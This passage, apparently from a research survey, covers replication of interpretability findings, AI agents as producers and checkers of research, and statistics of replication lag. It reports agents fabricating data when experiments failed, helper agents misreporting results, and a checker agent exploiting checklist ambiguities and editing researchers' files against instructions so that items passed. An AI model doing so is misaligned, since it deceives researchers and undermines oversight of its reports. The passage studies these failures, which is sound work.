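- whatever the agent could read about the expected answer, including earlier papers

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) provides evidence that logs and code help a language model detect when an automated research system has tried several options and reported only the best. The model was right 53.5% of the time with the paper alone, little better than guessing, and 70.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Its accuracy at detecting misleading choices of metric rose from 49.0% to 73.5%.

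Checking the logs can also clear an agent of suspicion. In one study that Bai and colleagues examined, human reviewers criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification. The code showed that the switch was automatic and happened when another model failed to load. The report should have disclosed this, but the agent had not searched for a model that gave a better answer.

The list of discarded runs matters most for the statistics. If an agent runs 40 independent analyses of a nonexistent effect at the 5% level, it has an 87% chance of getting at least one significant result. A replicator who knows about all 40 can correct for them. Without that record, the original *p*-value is close to meaningless, and the replicator has to judge the finding from new data.

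## AI agents as producers and as checkers of findings

Replicating an interpretability finding mostly means running code on a model, which suits AI agents. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk by one of Bai's co-authors, calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents, because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and interventions can test many of the claims directly. Agents could therefore check findings as well as produce them, without waiting for a person to find the time. How much this helps depends on what mistakes agents make in each role and whether they are the same mistakes.

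### Agents as researchers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of agents as researchers, though the test is only partly about interpretability. The researchers gave an agent the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then asked the papers' own authors to review the results as conference submissions. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how a model for tabular data could detect that its data had changed. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate computing budget.

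The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, and wrote complete papers. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, mainly because the agents judged evidence badly. In the tabular study, the agent considered six approaches, abandoned them all within the first fourteen hours after small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One reviewer called this inference "a huge leap". Errors like this are particularly hard to correct through replication because people rarely return to an approach they believe has failed.

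Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to support a better story, and the agents dropped their more attractive claims when the results contradicted those claims. Helper agents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. When the researchers repeated the tabular study with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same weaknesses appeared.

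Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. But the papers were bad enough that bias probably did not decide the verdicts. The results are weaker evidence about newer models, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes less scrupulous behaviour by agents in everyday interpretability work. The agents sometimes made up data when a bug blocked the real experiment. They called an F1 score of 0.5, where 1 is perfect classification, "meaningful signal". They also accepted 100% accuracy as real when an error in their own code had caused it. Goodfire gives examples but no rates, and expected many of these habits to fade as models improved. The honest reporting in the later study fits that expectation, but a handful of runs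 cannot confirm it.

Agents also have trouble with the smaller task of describing a single feature. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, researchers checked automatic explanations of 50 SAE features from Gemma 2 by hand and found that 38% failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some described the text that activated a feature when the feature was about the model's next output, and some were simply wrong. The researchers then built an agent that could test its own hypotheses and steer the model. Its explanations scored about as well as those from the existing automatic pipeline, and explanations by human experts scored worse than both.

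The experts may really have been worse at describing features, or the scores may measure something other than whether an explanation is correct. The second possibility is plausible because features from random networks can also score well. If it is true, improving the agent would not raise the scores, and higher scores would not show that the agent had improved.

### Matching a published answer

Researchers often evaluate an interpretability agent by checking whether it arrives at an already published finding. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published circuits, ranging from 8 to 64 attention heads, and used the results to show what can go wrong.

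After the agent described each component's role, Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, grouped components with similar descriptions. GPT-5, acting as judge, then matched each description to one of the roles in the original paper. The agent's descriptions often matched the right roles, but it was rare for all of them to match.

A simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for a description without letting it run more experiments. The agent's own experiments were often sensible. For example, it tested the IOI heads on sentences about companies instead of people, and on sentences in which nobody gives anything. Either these experiments added little to the final descriptions, or comparing descriptions with published roles is too crude to detect what they added.

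When an agent's answer matches a published finding, the match is weak evidence of discovery, partly because the agent may remember the finding. Claude could already recall the IOI circuit, but this was hard to notice from its work because it never mentioned recognising the task, usually avoided the original paper's terminology, and still got some roles wrong. Imperfect answers in new wording therefore do not prove that an agent worked them out. The judge, GPT-5, also showed signs of remembering the IOI circuit.

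Goodfire reports giving an agent an SAE for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and asking it to find interesting features. The agent picked out a feature that responds to ribosomal RNA, but researchers had already described this feature in the preprint introducing Evo 2. The agent may have rediscovered it independently, but Goodfire does not report checking whether the agent's model had been trained on the preprint.

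An agent can also guess the answer. For the entity tracking task, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box, Claude proposed an algorithm similar to the published one without doing any experiments. The range of plausible answers is often small, because researchers have described only a few kinds of components. The published greater-than circuit has two roles, one for all eight of its attention heads and one for all four of its MLP blocks, so an agent can guess a component's role largely from its type.

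To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results it received for the IOI task. They mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0, the agent sees the real results, and at α = 1 it sees only noise. Accuracy fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so the agent did use the evidence. An agent that recited the published answer would have done equally well at every α. Below 0.7, the noise made little difference, perhaps because the real pattern was still visible or because the agent filled the gaps from memory. The test also cannot rule out that the agent remembered the list of possible roles and used the experiments only to choose among them.

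A replicator can make it harder for an agent to rely on recall by reordering the attention heads within each layer. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes remembered head numbers useless. The agent could still remember which roles to expect the heads to play, so a task that nobody has published on is a safer test.

The opposite problem arises when an agent disagrees with the published answer and is right. For example, the agent's experiments cast doubt on the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M before Haklay and colleagues ran their larger test. In the entity tracking circuit, both of their systems found several heads that did not consistently behave as the original paper described. Scoring by agreement counts such observations as mistakes, so an agent that repeats the literature can outscore one that notices a flaw in it. A disagreement should lead to a new experiment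 that can show which side is right. Even if the new evidence counts against the published label, the agent's alternative may also be wrong.

### Scoring without a published answer

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that does not depend on earlier papers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's behaviour. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies. The researchers swapped each set separately between two heads, measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed, and averaged the two changes to get a distance between the heads.

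A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the average distance to the other heads in the same group, and *b* is the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

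For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the published grouping scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03. Across the five circuits tested this way, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The score can distinguish expert groupings from random ones, although even the experts' groups are not very distinct by this measure. The rank correlation between the score and agreement with the published groupings was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small but only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia-160M.

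The score measures only the grouping, so an agent could put all the name movers together and describe their function wrongly without lowering its score. It also doesn't solve the memory problem, since an agent that remembered the published groups would get the published score. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept, which seems right.

### Circuits with known answers

Another way to keep agents from answering from memory is to test them on networks whose mechanisms are known but not described in famous papers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. Tracr compiled each network's weights from a short program. Further training then made the weights resemble those of an ordinary model while keeping each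 component's job the same. Khan and colleagues left out the IOI task because agents might remember it.

The agent HyVE (short for Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) receives the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a hypothesis about the component's role and designs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. Finally, it describes each component, assigns it one of five role tags (such as "indicator" for a component that detects the letter x) and describes what the whole circuit does.

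| Model behind HyVE | Correct role tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The 79% is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that always answered "mapper", the correct tag for 72 of the 163 components, would score 44%. Qwen got two thirds of the tags right while giving mostly wrong descriptions, so a correct tag is weak evidence that an agent has understood the component. The descriptions are more informative, and even the best models lost about 40% of the available marks on them.

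The stronger models rarely made mistakes when forming hypotheses. Khan and colleagues inspected the work on 17 components by hand and scored how well each hypothesis followed from the observations. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.94 out of 2. The planned tests were weaker, with average scores of 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. In one case, an agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens. Its test checked whether disabling the component made the model worse at spotting spam, but not whether the component used information from earlier tokens.

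GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed, often because it confused array dimensions or misused a software library. When HyVE ran out of attempts without confirming a hypothesis, it kept the last one as a tentative explanation. Anyone using such a system needs to see which explanations passed a test and which were kept without confirmation.

Removing the validation stage did surprisingly little harm to the scores. Claude's tag accuracy fell from 79% to 73% and GPT-5.4's from 74% to 70%, while Qwen's rose by a point. An agent can often reach the right answer without testing it, so a benchmark that scores only answers barely penalises skipping the tests. On 31 of the tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, described the circuit's overall task as accurately as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of them. In 12 others it relied on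 observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it never loaded the network and guessed from the examples.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. People judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a component's correlation with the answer as proof that the component helped to produce it. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the artificial circuits, so a researcher who picked an agent by that score would have chosen the worst of the three for the real model. One circuit is not enough to rank the models, but this result shows that performance on small artificial networks may not transfer.

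### Agents as checkers

Bai and colleagues ran the largest test of an agent as a checker of interpretability research. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code. Of the 30 pieces of research it evaluated, ten were agents' attempts to replicate known results, ten were agents' studies of open questions, and ten were code repositories from human researchers.

MechEvalAgent checks research against about 20 pass-or-fail items covering coherence (whether the conclusions follow from the results), reproducibility (whether the code runs and a fresh attempt gives the same results) and generalisability (whether the finding extends to another model or new data). It evaluated each piece of research three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any run. For comparison, one of three human evaluators applied the same checklist to each piece.

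More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, but a project can fail an item even if its findings are true. It can fail because code is repeated, because a code block crashes before the agent fixes the problem in the next one, or because a replicated number differs from the original by more than 5%, even if the new number is better. If a project had an independent 80% chance of passing each of the 11 items, it would have only a 9% chance of passing them all.

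Passing the test on a new model does not prove a finding either, because the finding only has to hold in one example, and the agent may try up to three alternatives to find one.

A failed item can be serious, however. One agent looked for the IOI circuit and found one that retained −4.2% of the full model's gap between the two names, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent still concluded that its results strongly supported the expected mechanism. Human re-examinations of the IOI circuit found that this mechanism is broadly right, so anyone who checked only the agent's conclusion would have counted this as a successful replication, even though its experiment gave no support for the mechanism. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published answer. Its instructions had also told it which hypothesis to test.

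In another project, an agent claimed to have found the circuit that recognises unanswerable questions. Disabling this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components, and this failed check is direct evidence against the finding.

The human evaluators identified 87 issues. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported another 51 that the humans had not identified. One of the 20 it missed was a misleading number in the report of a study on multilingual instructions. The report presented a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it were an average across all the tasks, but it came from the translation task alone.

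Bai and colleagues also report more than 80% agreement between MechEvalAgent and the humans, but this figure is easy to reach. The humans found about three issues per project on a checklist of about 20 items. If each issue is one failed item, a checker that passed everything would have agreed with them on roughly 85% of the items. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the issues the humans identified, which is a better guide to its value.

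It is harder to say how many of the 51 extra issues were real. Some were, including the undisclosed use of only 20 examples in the acronym study. Others probably reflect different readings of the checklist, since the agent and the humans often disagreed about whether code was redundant. MechEvalAgent also had three attempts at finding problems, while the humans had one. The three human evaluators rated the quality of the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had co-written the paper, and ratings from outside experts would have been more convincing.

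Running the code made a large difference. Bai and colleagues tested two versions of the checker that could not run code, one that read only the final report and another that could read all the files. On average, these versions agreed with the humans about 45% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because they failed far too many items.

The full version, by contrast, tended to avoid negative verdicts. It used ambiguities in the checklist to pass items, and in early runs it sometimes edited the researchers' files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. Anyone who uses an agent as a checker should do the same.

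The 30 projects also offer a rough comparison between human and AI researchers. The human repositories passed 78.9% of their items, compared with 75.0% for the agents' replications and 75.7% for their open-ended studies. With ten projects in each group and different topics, these gaps are too small to mean much. The largest difference was on the item requiring error bars or significance tests, which 60% of the human repositories passed and none of the agents' projects did.

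These pass rates do not measure how often findings hold up, because the tidiness of the code does not determine whether a finding is sound. None of the studies described here, including Bai and colleagues', compares how often AI-assisted and unaided findings survive independent replication, and a quality-adjusted speedup depends on that comparison.

### When producer and checker share a model

To check an agent's experiment, Bai and colleagues had the same model repeat it in a fresh session. A fresh session removes the memory of the original work, but the model keeps the habits and beliefs it acquired in training.

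Repeated checks by the same model can create far more confidence than they justify. Suppose a checker shares the misconceptions behind 30% of a producer's false findings and always misses those, while missing 10% of the others at random. A single check lets through 37% of the false findings. Running the check three times and rejecting any finding that draws an objection removes nearly all the random misses, but still lets through just over 30%. If all the misses had been random, three checks would have let through only about 5%.

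The size of the shared portion in practice is unknown, but a model can catch some of its own errors. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the main agent caught material that its helpers had made up. Each agent also had a reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later raised, such as the use of hand-picked examples.

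The reviewer was worse at judging how much each objection mattered. It listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones and mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Since both papers were bad, it is unclear whether the reviewer could recognise a good one.

Bai and colleagues' results give some further evidence that MechEvalAgent does not overlook the kinds of mistakes it would make itself. It agreed with the human evaluators on 86.4% of items for the agents' replications and on 80.5% for both the open-ended studies and the human repositories. If it overlooked such mistakes, agreement should have been lower on the agents' work than on the human repositories. This evidence is weak because overall agreement depends mostly on items that pass, and because the humans may have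 missed the same errors.

Checking findings with a model from another company helps with some problems. Goodfire gives an example in which GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4, although a second copy of Claude might have found it too. Models from different companies can still have training data in common. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both recalled the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, so if they agree about the role of an attention head in that circuit, both answers may come from the same paper.

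A related concern is that AI judges can favour their own writing. Khan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the descriptions, and both were also among the models being tested. The researchers therefore used the lower of the two grades and compared the results with human ratings on a sample. For component descriptions, agreement beyond chance was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. The grades are therefore reasonably trustworthy for small circuits with known answers, but judging is harder when nobody knows the right answer.

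Goodfire suggests running several agents on the same question and treating agreement between them as replication. This is reasonable if the agents use different methods and are unlikely to make the same errors. If ten copies of one model all choose the same unsuitable metric, their agreement provides no more evidence than a single experiment would.

Using the same model to produce and check a finding is riskier when the check depends on the model's judgement. It hardly matters which model runs a script to see whether it gives 0.66 or 0.72. But deciding whether an effect is large enough, whether a metric suits the claim or whether a description fits a feature takes judgement, and for such checks a copy of the producer should not count as independent. Nor should a checker count as independent if it has seen the producer's conclusions or could have learned the expected answer in training. In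 these cases, a person or at least a different model should make the judgement, preferably on a task that neither has read about.

### Can agents shorten the wait?

Agents check findings faster than people do. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes to check a project by another agent and about an hour to check a human-written repository, which took a person 3.35 hours on average. But a replication arrives after many months, most of which pass before anyone starts, so saving two hours matters little. It matters more that an agent can start on the day a finding appears, even if no researcher is interested in it.

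Using agents to check findings is already realistic for re-runs, and probably for many new implementations, additional seeds and standard null models. Kirgis and colleagues say that agents can now reproduce published research far better than two years ago. Such checks could quickly reveal missing files, undisclosed choices and results that also appear in random networks. Researchers found several of the best-known problems with probes and SAEs through fairly simple comparisons of this kind, which an agent could have run early if someone had thought to ask for them.

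An agent that repeats a flawed method perfectly will only confirm the flawed result sooner, so checking a finding also requires thinking of the right comparison, which is harder to automate. HyVE's tests often missed part of the claim, even on tiny networks, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did not respond well to serious criticism.

People also have to read what the agents produce, and Goodfire found that human validation was becoming the main limit on its work with agents. A checker that raises false alarms adds to this work, since somebody has to examine each one. Unless people can trust the checker's verdicts, findings will still be delayed until someone has time to review them, even if no person has to replicate them.

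Researchers need to know how often an AI checker is wrong before they can trust it, and *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that they do not yet have the tools to evaluate evaluation agents. They can partly address this by giving the checker an unlabeled mix of sound and deliberately flawed findings and counting its misses and false alarms. The flaws should include wrong explanations as well as broken code. Otherwise the checker may look reliable because it catches the errors that are easiest to find.

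Until agents get better at testing explanations, they will speed up the detection of some errors more than others. They may find broken code within hours, but a wrong explanation of a real effect can still take years to detect. The agent checks that a finding passes in its first week are mostly the easy ones, so early pass rates will probably overstate how many findings eventually hold up.

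## How long replication results take to arrive

The best-known re-examinations of interpretability findings appeared between four months and almost two years after the original work. This delay, called the replication lag, has several stages.

### The stages of the lag

Someone first has to notice the finding and think of a test worth running. This stage can take any amount of time, and for many findings it may never end. In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues predicted that unsupervised methods would keep confusing what a model knows with what a simulated character believes. In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that they had tested eight probes from earlier work on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers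 came from the same character. This is not an exact test of the prediction, which covered only unsupervised methods, but the problem is much the same, and the probes' weakness took a long time to discover.

The replicator then needs the code, the data and a model to run them on. Sometimes only the researchers being criticised can supply these. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann criticised a lie-detection method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, as well as CCS, an unsupervised method by Burns and colleagues. They thank Azaria and Mitchell for sharing their code and datasets, and the Center for AI Safety for the use of its computers. The work could have taken months longer if Azaria and Mitchell had been less cooperative.

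The replication work itself can be quick if it only involves running existing code on a small model. It takes longer when the test needs new material. For example, people reviewed all 8,916 model responses in Von Klinski and colleagues' dataset.

How much delay publication adds depends on which version is counted. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) presented its SAE features on 4 October 2023. Heap and colleagues posted their comparison with random networks 483 days later and revised it after another 363 days, with a new title and a more careful conclusion. Using the revised version's date would give a lag of 846 days. Conference dates can produce a negative lag. Gao and colleagues announced their weight-sparse models in November 2025, and a critical replication appeared before the work reached ICML in 2026. It is therefore best to use the date of the first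 public version for both the original paper and the replication, and to note any later change in the verdict.

The original authors may then respond. Their response comes after the lag has ended, but it affects how soon anyone can rely on the result. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered the criticism of subspace patching about two months after it appeared, and the dispute is still partly open.

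### Dates for some prominent findings

The table lists first-posting dates for findings from the earlier sections, including some that held up. Intervals in months are approximate. Distributed alignment search, in the fourth row, is a method of finding a direction to patch. It is one of the methods that Makelov and colleagues' criticism covers.

| Finding | First posted | Re-examination | First posted | Interval | Short verdict |
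|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4's neuron descriptions | 9 May 2023 | Huang and colleagues | 19 Sep 2023 | 133 days | High error rates |
| Burns and colleagues: CCS | 7 Dec 2022 | Levinstein and Herrmann | 30 Jun 2023 | 205 days | Probes generalise badly |
| Gao and colleagues: weight-sparse circuits | 13 Nov 2025 | LessWrong replication | Before July 2026 | Under 8 months | Smaller circuits mostly hold; pruning is unreliable |
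| Distributed alignment search | Mar 2023 | Makelov and colleagues | Nov 2023 | 9 months | Disputed |
| Chughtai and colleagues: combining permutations | Feb 2023 | Stander and colleagues | Dec 2023 | 10 months | Each account partly right |
| Meng and colleagues: where facts are stored | Feb 2022 | Hase and colleagues | Jan 2023 | 11 months | Tracing does not show where to edit |
| Burns and colleagues: hidden knowledge | 7 Dec 2022 | *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* | 2 Dec 2023 | 360 days | A narrower claim holds |
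| Burns and colleagues: CCS | 7 Dec 2022 | Farquhar and colleagues | 15 Dec 2023 | 373 days | Probes can track something else |
| Hanna and colleagues: greater-than circuit | Spring 2023 | uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | 20 Jul 2024 | 15 months | Largely holds |
| Bricken and colleagues: SAE features | 4 Oct 2023 | Heap and colleagues | 29 Jan 2025 | 483 days | Scores are similar for random networks |
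| Wang and colleagues: IOI faithfulness | 1 Nov 2022 | Miller and colleagues | 11 Jul 2024 | 618 days | Score depends on the ablation method |
| Wang and colleagues: IOI head roles | 1 Nov 2022 | Tigges and colleagues | Jul 2024 | 20 months | Holds in other models |
| Wang and colleagues: IOI circuit | 1 Nov 2022 | uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso | 20 Jul 2024 | 627 days | Fails on some prompts |

The table covers a selected sample of prominent claims and is not an estimate for the field. Researchers were interested enough in each of these findings to spend weeks or months on it. Replication results for a more ordinary finding probably take longer to arrive, if anyone tests it at all, so the table's average interval would be a poor guide to when to expect them.

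The effect of selection on the verdicts is less clear. People tend to test claims they already doubt, and a refutation attracts more attention than a confirmation, which would make the recorded failure rate too high. But the findings in the table mostly come from skilled teams that published enough detail for others to test them. Findings from less careful work may fail more often without anybody checking, which would make the recorded rate too low. It is not known which bias is larger.

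Each interval is also only an upper limit on the lag, because somebody may have published an earlier test. Informal criticism is especially easy to miss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023), for example, cites a piece called *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*. An objection ends the lag only if it comes with a test, so anyone compiling such a table has to check blog posts as well as papers for tests.

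Recent findings can appear in the table only if they were re-examined quickly. The weight-sparse work, for example, was less than eleven months old in early October 2026. Findings published in the same month as that work are missing if they will take two years to test. The difference between the 2025 row and the 2022 rows is therefore not evidence that replication has sped up.

The rows are not independent either. Three of them are re-examinations of the IOI circuit that appeared in the same month, after a wait of about twenty months. Their timing may have a common cause, such as better tools or a conference timetable, so treating them as three separate measurements of the lag would exaggerate how much is known.

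### How long an attempt takes

Better data on timing exist for machine learning in general, though they come from one person. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) described his attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote his own code without looking at the original code, and usually counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims. He reproduced 162 papers (63.5%). He left out papers from 2018 onwards because some papers take longer than others to reproduce, and unfinished attempts would have made the recent ones look less reproducible.

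In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2021) examined how long his replication attempts had taken. His reference manager had recorded when he started on each paper, and the public history of his software library showed when he finished many of the implementations. Together, these records gave usable times for 90 of the 162 successes. The mean was 218.8 days, about four times the median of 53.5, because a minority of papers took many months or years.

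Survival analysis comes from medicine, where researchers use it to study the time until an event such as death. Raff used it to study the time until a successful reproduction. He treated each failure as a censored observation, meaning an attempt that might have succeeded with more time. He had no record of how long he had spent on the failures, so he assigned 218.8 days to each one. Using 53.5 days instead gave qualitatively similar results.

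He then used a Cox model to estimate how a paper's properties affect the rate of success:

rate at time *t* = baseline rate at time *t* × exp(*β* · *x*)

Here *x* is a list of the paper's properties and *β* gives a weight for each. The rate is roughly the chance that a paper Raff has not yet reproduced will be reproduced in the next day. The rate was 4.46 times the baseline for papers with excellent readability and 0.27 times the baseline for those with low readability. Raff describes these factors as changes in reproduction time, but they multiply the rate, and their effect on time depends on how the baseline changes over time.

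The readability result is also partly circular. Raff rated a paper excellent if he had to read it only once to implement it, and low if he had to read it six or more times, so papers with lower ratings would be expected to take longer.

Raff's survival analysis dropped 72 successful reproductions because their times were missing, but kept the 93 failures. Successes therefore made up 49% of the papers in the analysis, compared with 63.5% in the full study. This makes the model unsuitable for estimating how many papers are reproducible, though it may not matter much for comparing the properties of papers.

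The main limitation here is that Raff measured how long each attempt took, not the time since the paper's publication. He began all his attempts in 2012 or later, so a paper from 1984 had been out for at least 27 years before he tried to reproduce it. His times also include breaks in which he worked on other things. As Raff stresses, they all come from one person, who chose the papers according to his own interests.

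His times still give a rough sense of scale. The median of 53.5 days is less than half the shortest interval in the table of interpretability findings. If attempts to replicate those findings take about as long, most of the lag occurs before the work starts or after it ends.

A successful reproduction in Raff's sense can also leave the original conclusion in doubt. He cites Dacrema and colleagues, who tried to reproduce 18 papers on recommendation systems. They reproduced seven with reasonable effort, but better-tuned older methods could outperform six of those. Raff acknowledges that his data would not reveal such problems. Most well-known failures in interpretability are of this kind, so his 63.5% reproduction rate is weak evidence of how often interpretability findings hold up.

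### Findings that nobody has refuted yet

Raff treated failed attempts as censored. For someone following a set of published findings, the event of interest is usually a reported failure, so the censored cases are the findings with no reported failure so far.

Suppose a researcher follows ten findings. Replicators report failures for three of them, 4, 8 and 14 months after publication. Three more are unrefuted, but they are new, and the researcher has observed them for only 6 months. The other four are unrefuted after 24 months.

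Seven of the ten findings are unrefuted, a share of 0.70. This is too optimistic an estimate for 24 months because it treats the three new findings as if they had already lasted that long. Excluding them gives 4/7, or 0.57, but ignores that they lasted through their first six months, when one of the other findings failed.

The Kaplan-Meier method uses each finding for as long as the researcher has observed it. Each time findings fail, it divides the number that failed at that point by the number still under observation, and reduces the unrefuted share by that fraction.

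| Month | Findings under observation | Failures | Share that did not fail | Unrefuted share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.60 |

Only six findings remain under observation at month 8, because one has failed and the three new ones have not reached that age. The estimate for 24 months is

9/10 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.60

The estimated share of reported failures is therefore 40%, not 30%. The method removes a bias, but with so few findings the estimate is still very uncertain. The standard formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.96, which includes both simpler answers.

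Using one curve for all findings assumes that new ones will fail at the same ages as old ones. This could easily be wrong if people produced the older findings and AI agents produced the newer ones. A researcher with enough data should estimate a separate curve for each group.

The surfaced share is the fraction of eventual failures that replicators have already reported. Calculating it requires knowing what fraction of these findings will eventually fail. If half will, the surfaced share is 0.10/0.50, or 20%, at six months and 80% at 24 months. If four fifths will, it is only 50% at 24 months. The curve stops at 24 months, so it does not show which fraction is right.

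### Unrefuted or untested

Kaplan-Meier curves work well for deaths because a death normally comes to light without anybody having to run an experiment. A false finding can sit in the literature indefinitely. The proportion of findings with a reported failure is the product of two quantities:

share reported as failed = share tested × failure rate among those tested

If replicators test 80% of findings within two years and half of those fail, 40% of all findings will have a reported failure. If they test only half and 80% of those fail, the figure is also 40%. The unrefuted share is 60% in both cases, although the second set of findings looks much worse.

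Like individual findings, methods can go untested. Researchers have used cross-layer transcoders to trace how models reach their answers and have often treated the results as reliable. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested them on a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that produced the same behaviour. This weakness does not refute Anthropic's Dallas finding, because it would remove the intermediate step about Texas from the results, not add a false one. But until someone ran such a test, the lack of a refutation was little reason to trust transcoder results in which a model appeared to skip an intermediate step.

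The ten invented findings can illustrate how to separate the time a finding waits for a test from whether it fails. Suppose that one of the four older findings passed a test in month 10, and that nobody has tested the other three or the three new ones. The researcher now tracks the time to each finding's first test result, whether pass or fail. At each result, the researcher divides the share of findings still untested by the number of untested findings under observation, and moves that amount from "untested" to "failed" or "passed".

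| Month | Untested findings under observation | Result | Untested share before | Amount moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | Failed | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 6 | Failed | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 5 | Passed | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 14 | 4 | Failed | 0.60 | 0.15 |

By 24 months, an estimated 40% of findings have failed a test, 15% have passed one and 45% are untested. The unrefuted share is still 60%, but three quarters of those findings are untested.

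Three of the four tested findings failed. Applying that rate to the six untested findings is reasonable only if replicators choose findings more or less at random, which they do not. Without this assumption, anywhere from one to seven of the ten findings could hold, depending on how many of the untested ones are true.

The time until a finding is tested and the outcome of that test therefore need separate models. The first should include whatever makes a test more likely, such as how prominent the finding is and whether the code is public. The second should estimate how often tested findings fail, and allow that untested ones may fail at a different rate.

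A comparison between AI-assisted and unaided findings can be badly misleading if it doesn't separate how often findings are tested from how often the tested ones fail. Suppose that half the findings in each group are false and that replicators choose at random which ones to test. Within a year, they test 60% of the AI-assisted findings, because agents left the code in good order, but only 20% of the unaided ones. The reported failures will then be 30% of all AI-assisted findings and 10% of all unaided ones. The AI-assisted findings will appear to fail three times as often, although both groups are equally reliable.

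A finding with several parts, such as the IOI circuit, also needs a separate entry for each part. Otherwise its verdict would depend on which test was published first.

### What could change the lag

Open materials should shorten the wait for code and data. OpenAI released its GPT-4 explanations and scores for every neuron it studied, and Huang and colleagues published their critique 133 days later, the shortest interval in the table. One case isn't enough to show that the release was the reason. GPT-2 small has been public since 2019, yet the tests of its IOI circuit in the table still took about twenty months to arrive.

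Shared tools also help with later tests. Miller and colleagues released a library with fast implementations of many ablation and circuit-finding methods, so the next person who doubts a circuit does not have to write their own. But a bug in the library could affect every study that uses it.

Raff's 2019 study suggests that authors' answers to questions may help an independent implementation more than their code does. Success was strongly associated with whether the authors replied to his emails, but not significantly associated with whether they had released their code. However, he deliberately avoided reading the code, so it could hardly have helped him directly. Authors with sound, well-documented work may also be more willing to discuss it, which could help explain the association with replies.

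Cheap AI agents could shorten the wait by testing findings that no person wants to test. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) uses an automated pipeline of language models to study individual weights across the full range of training text, which would be extremely slow by hand. A pipeline like this can test whether the original claim about weight-sparse models extends further, but its interpretations are new findings that also need checking.

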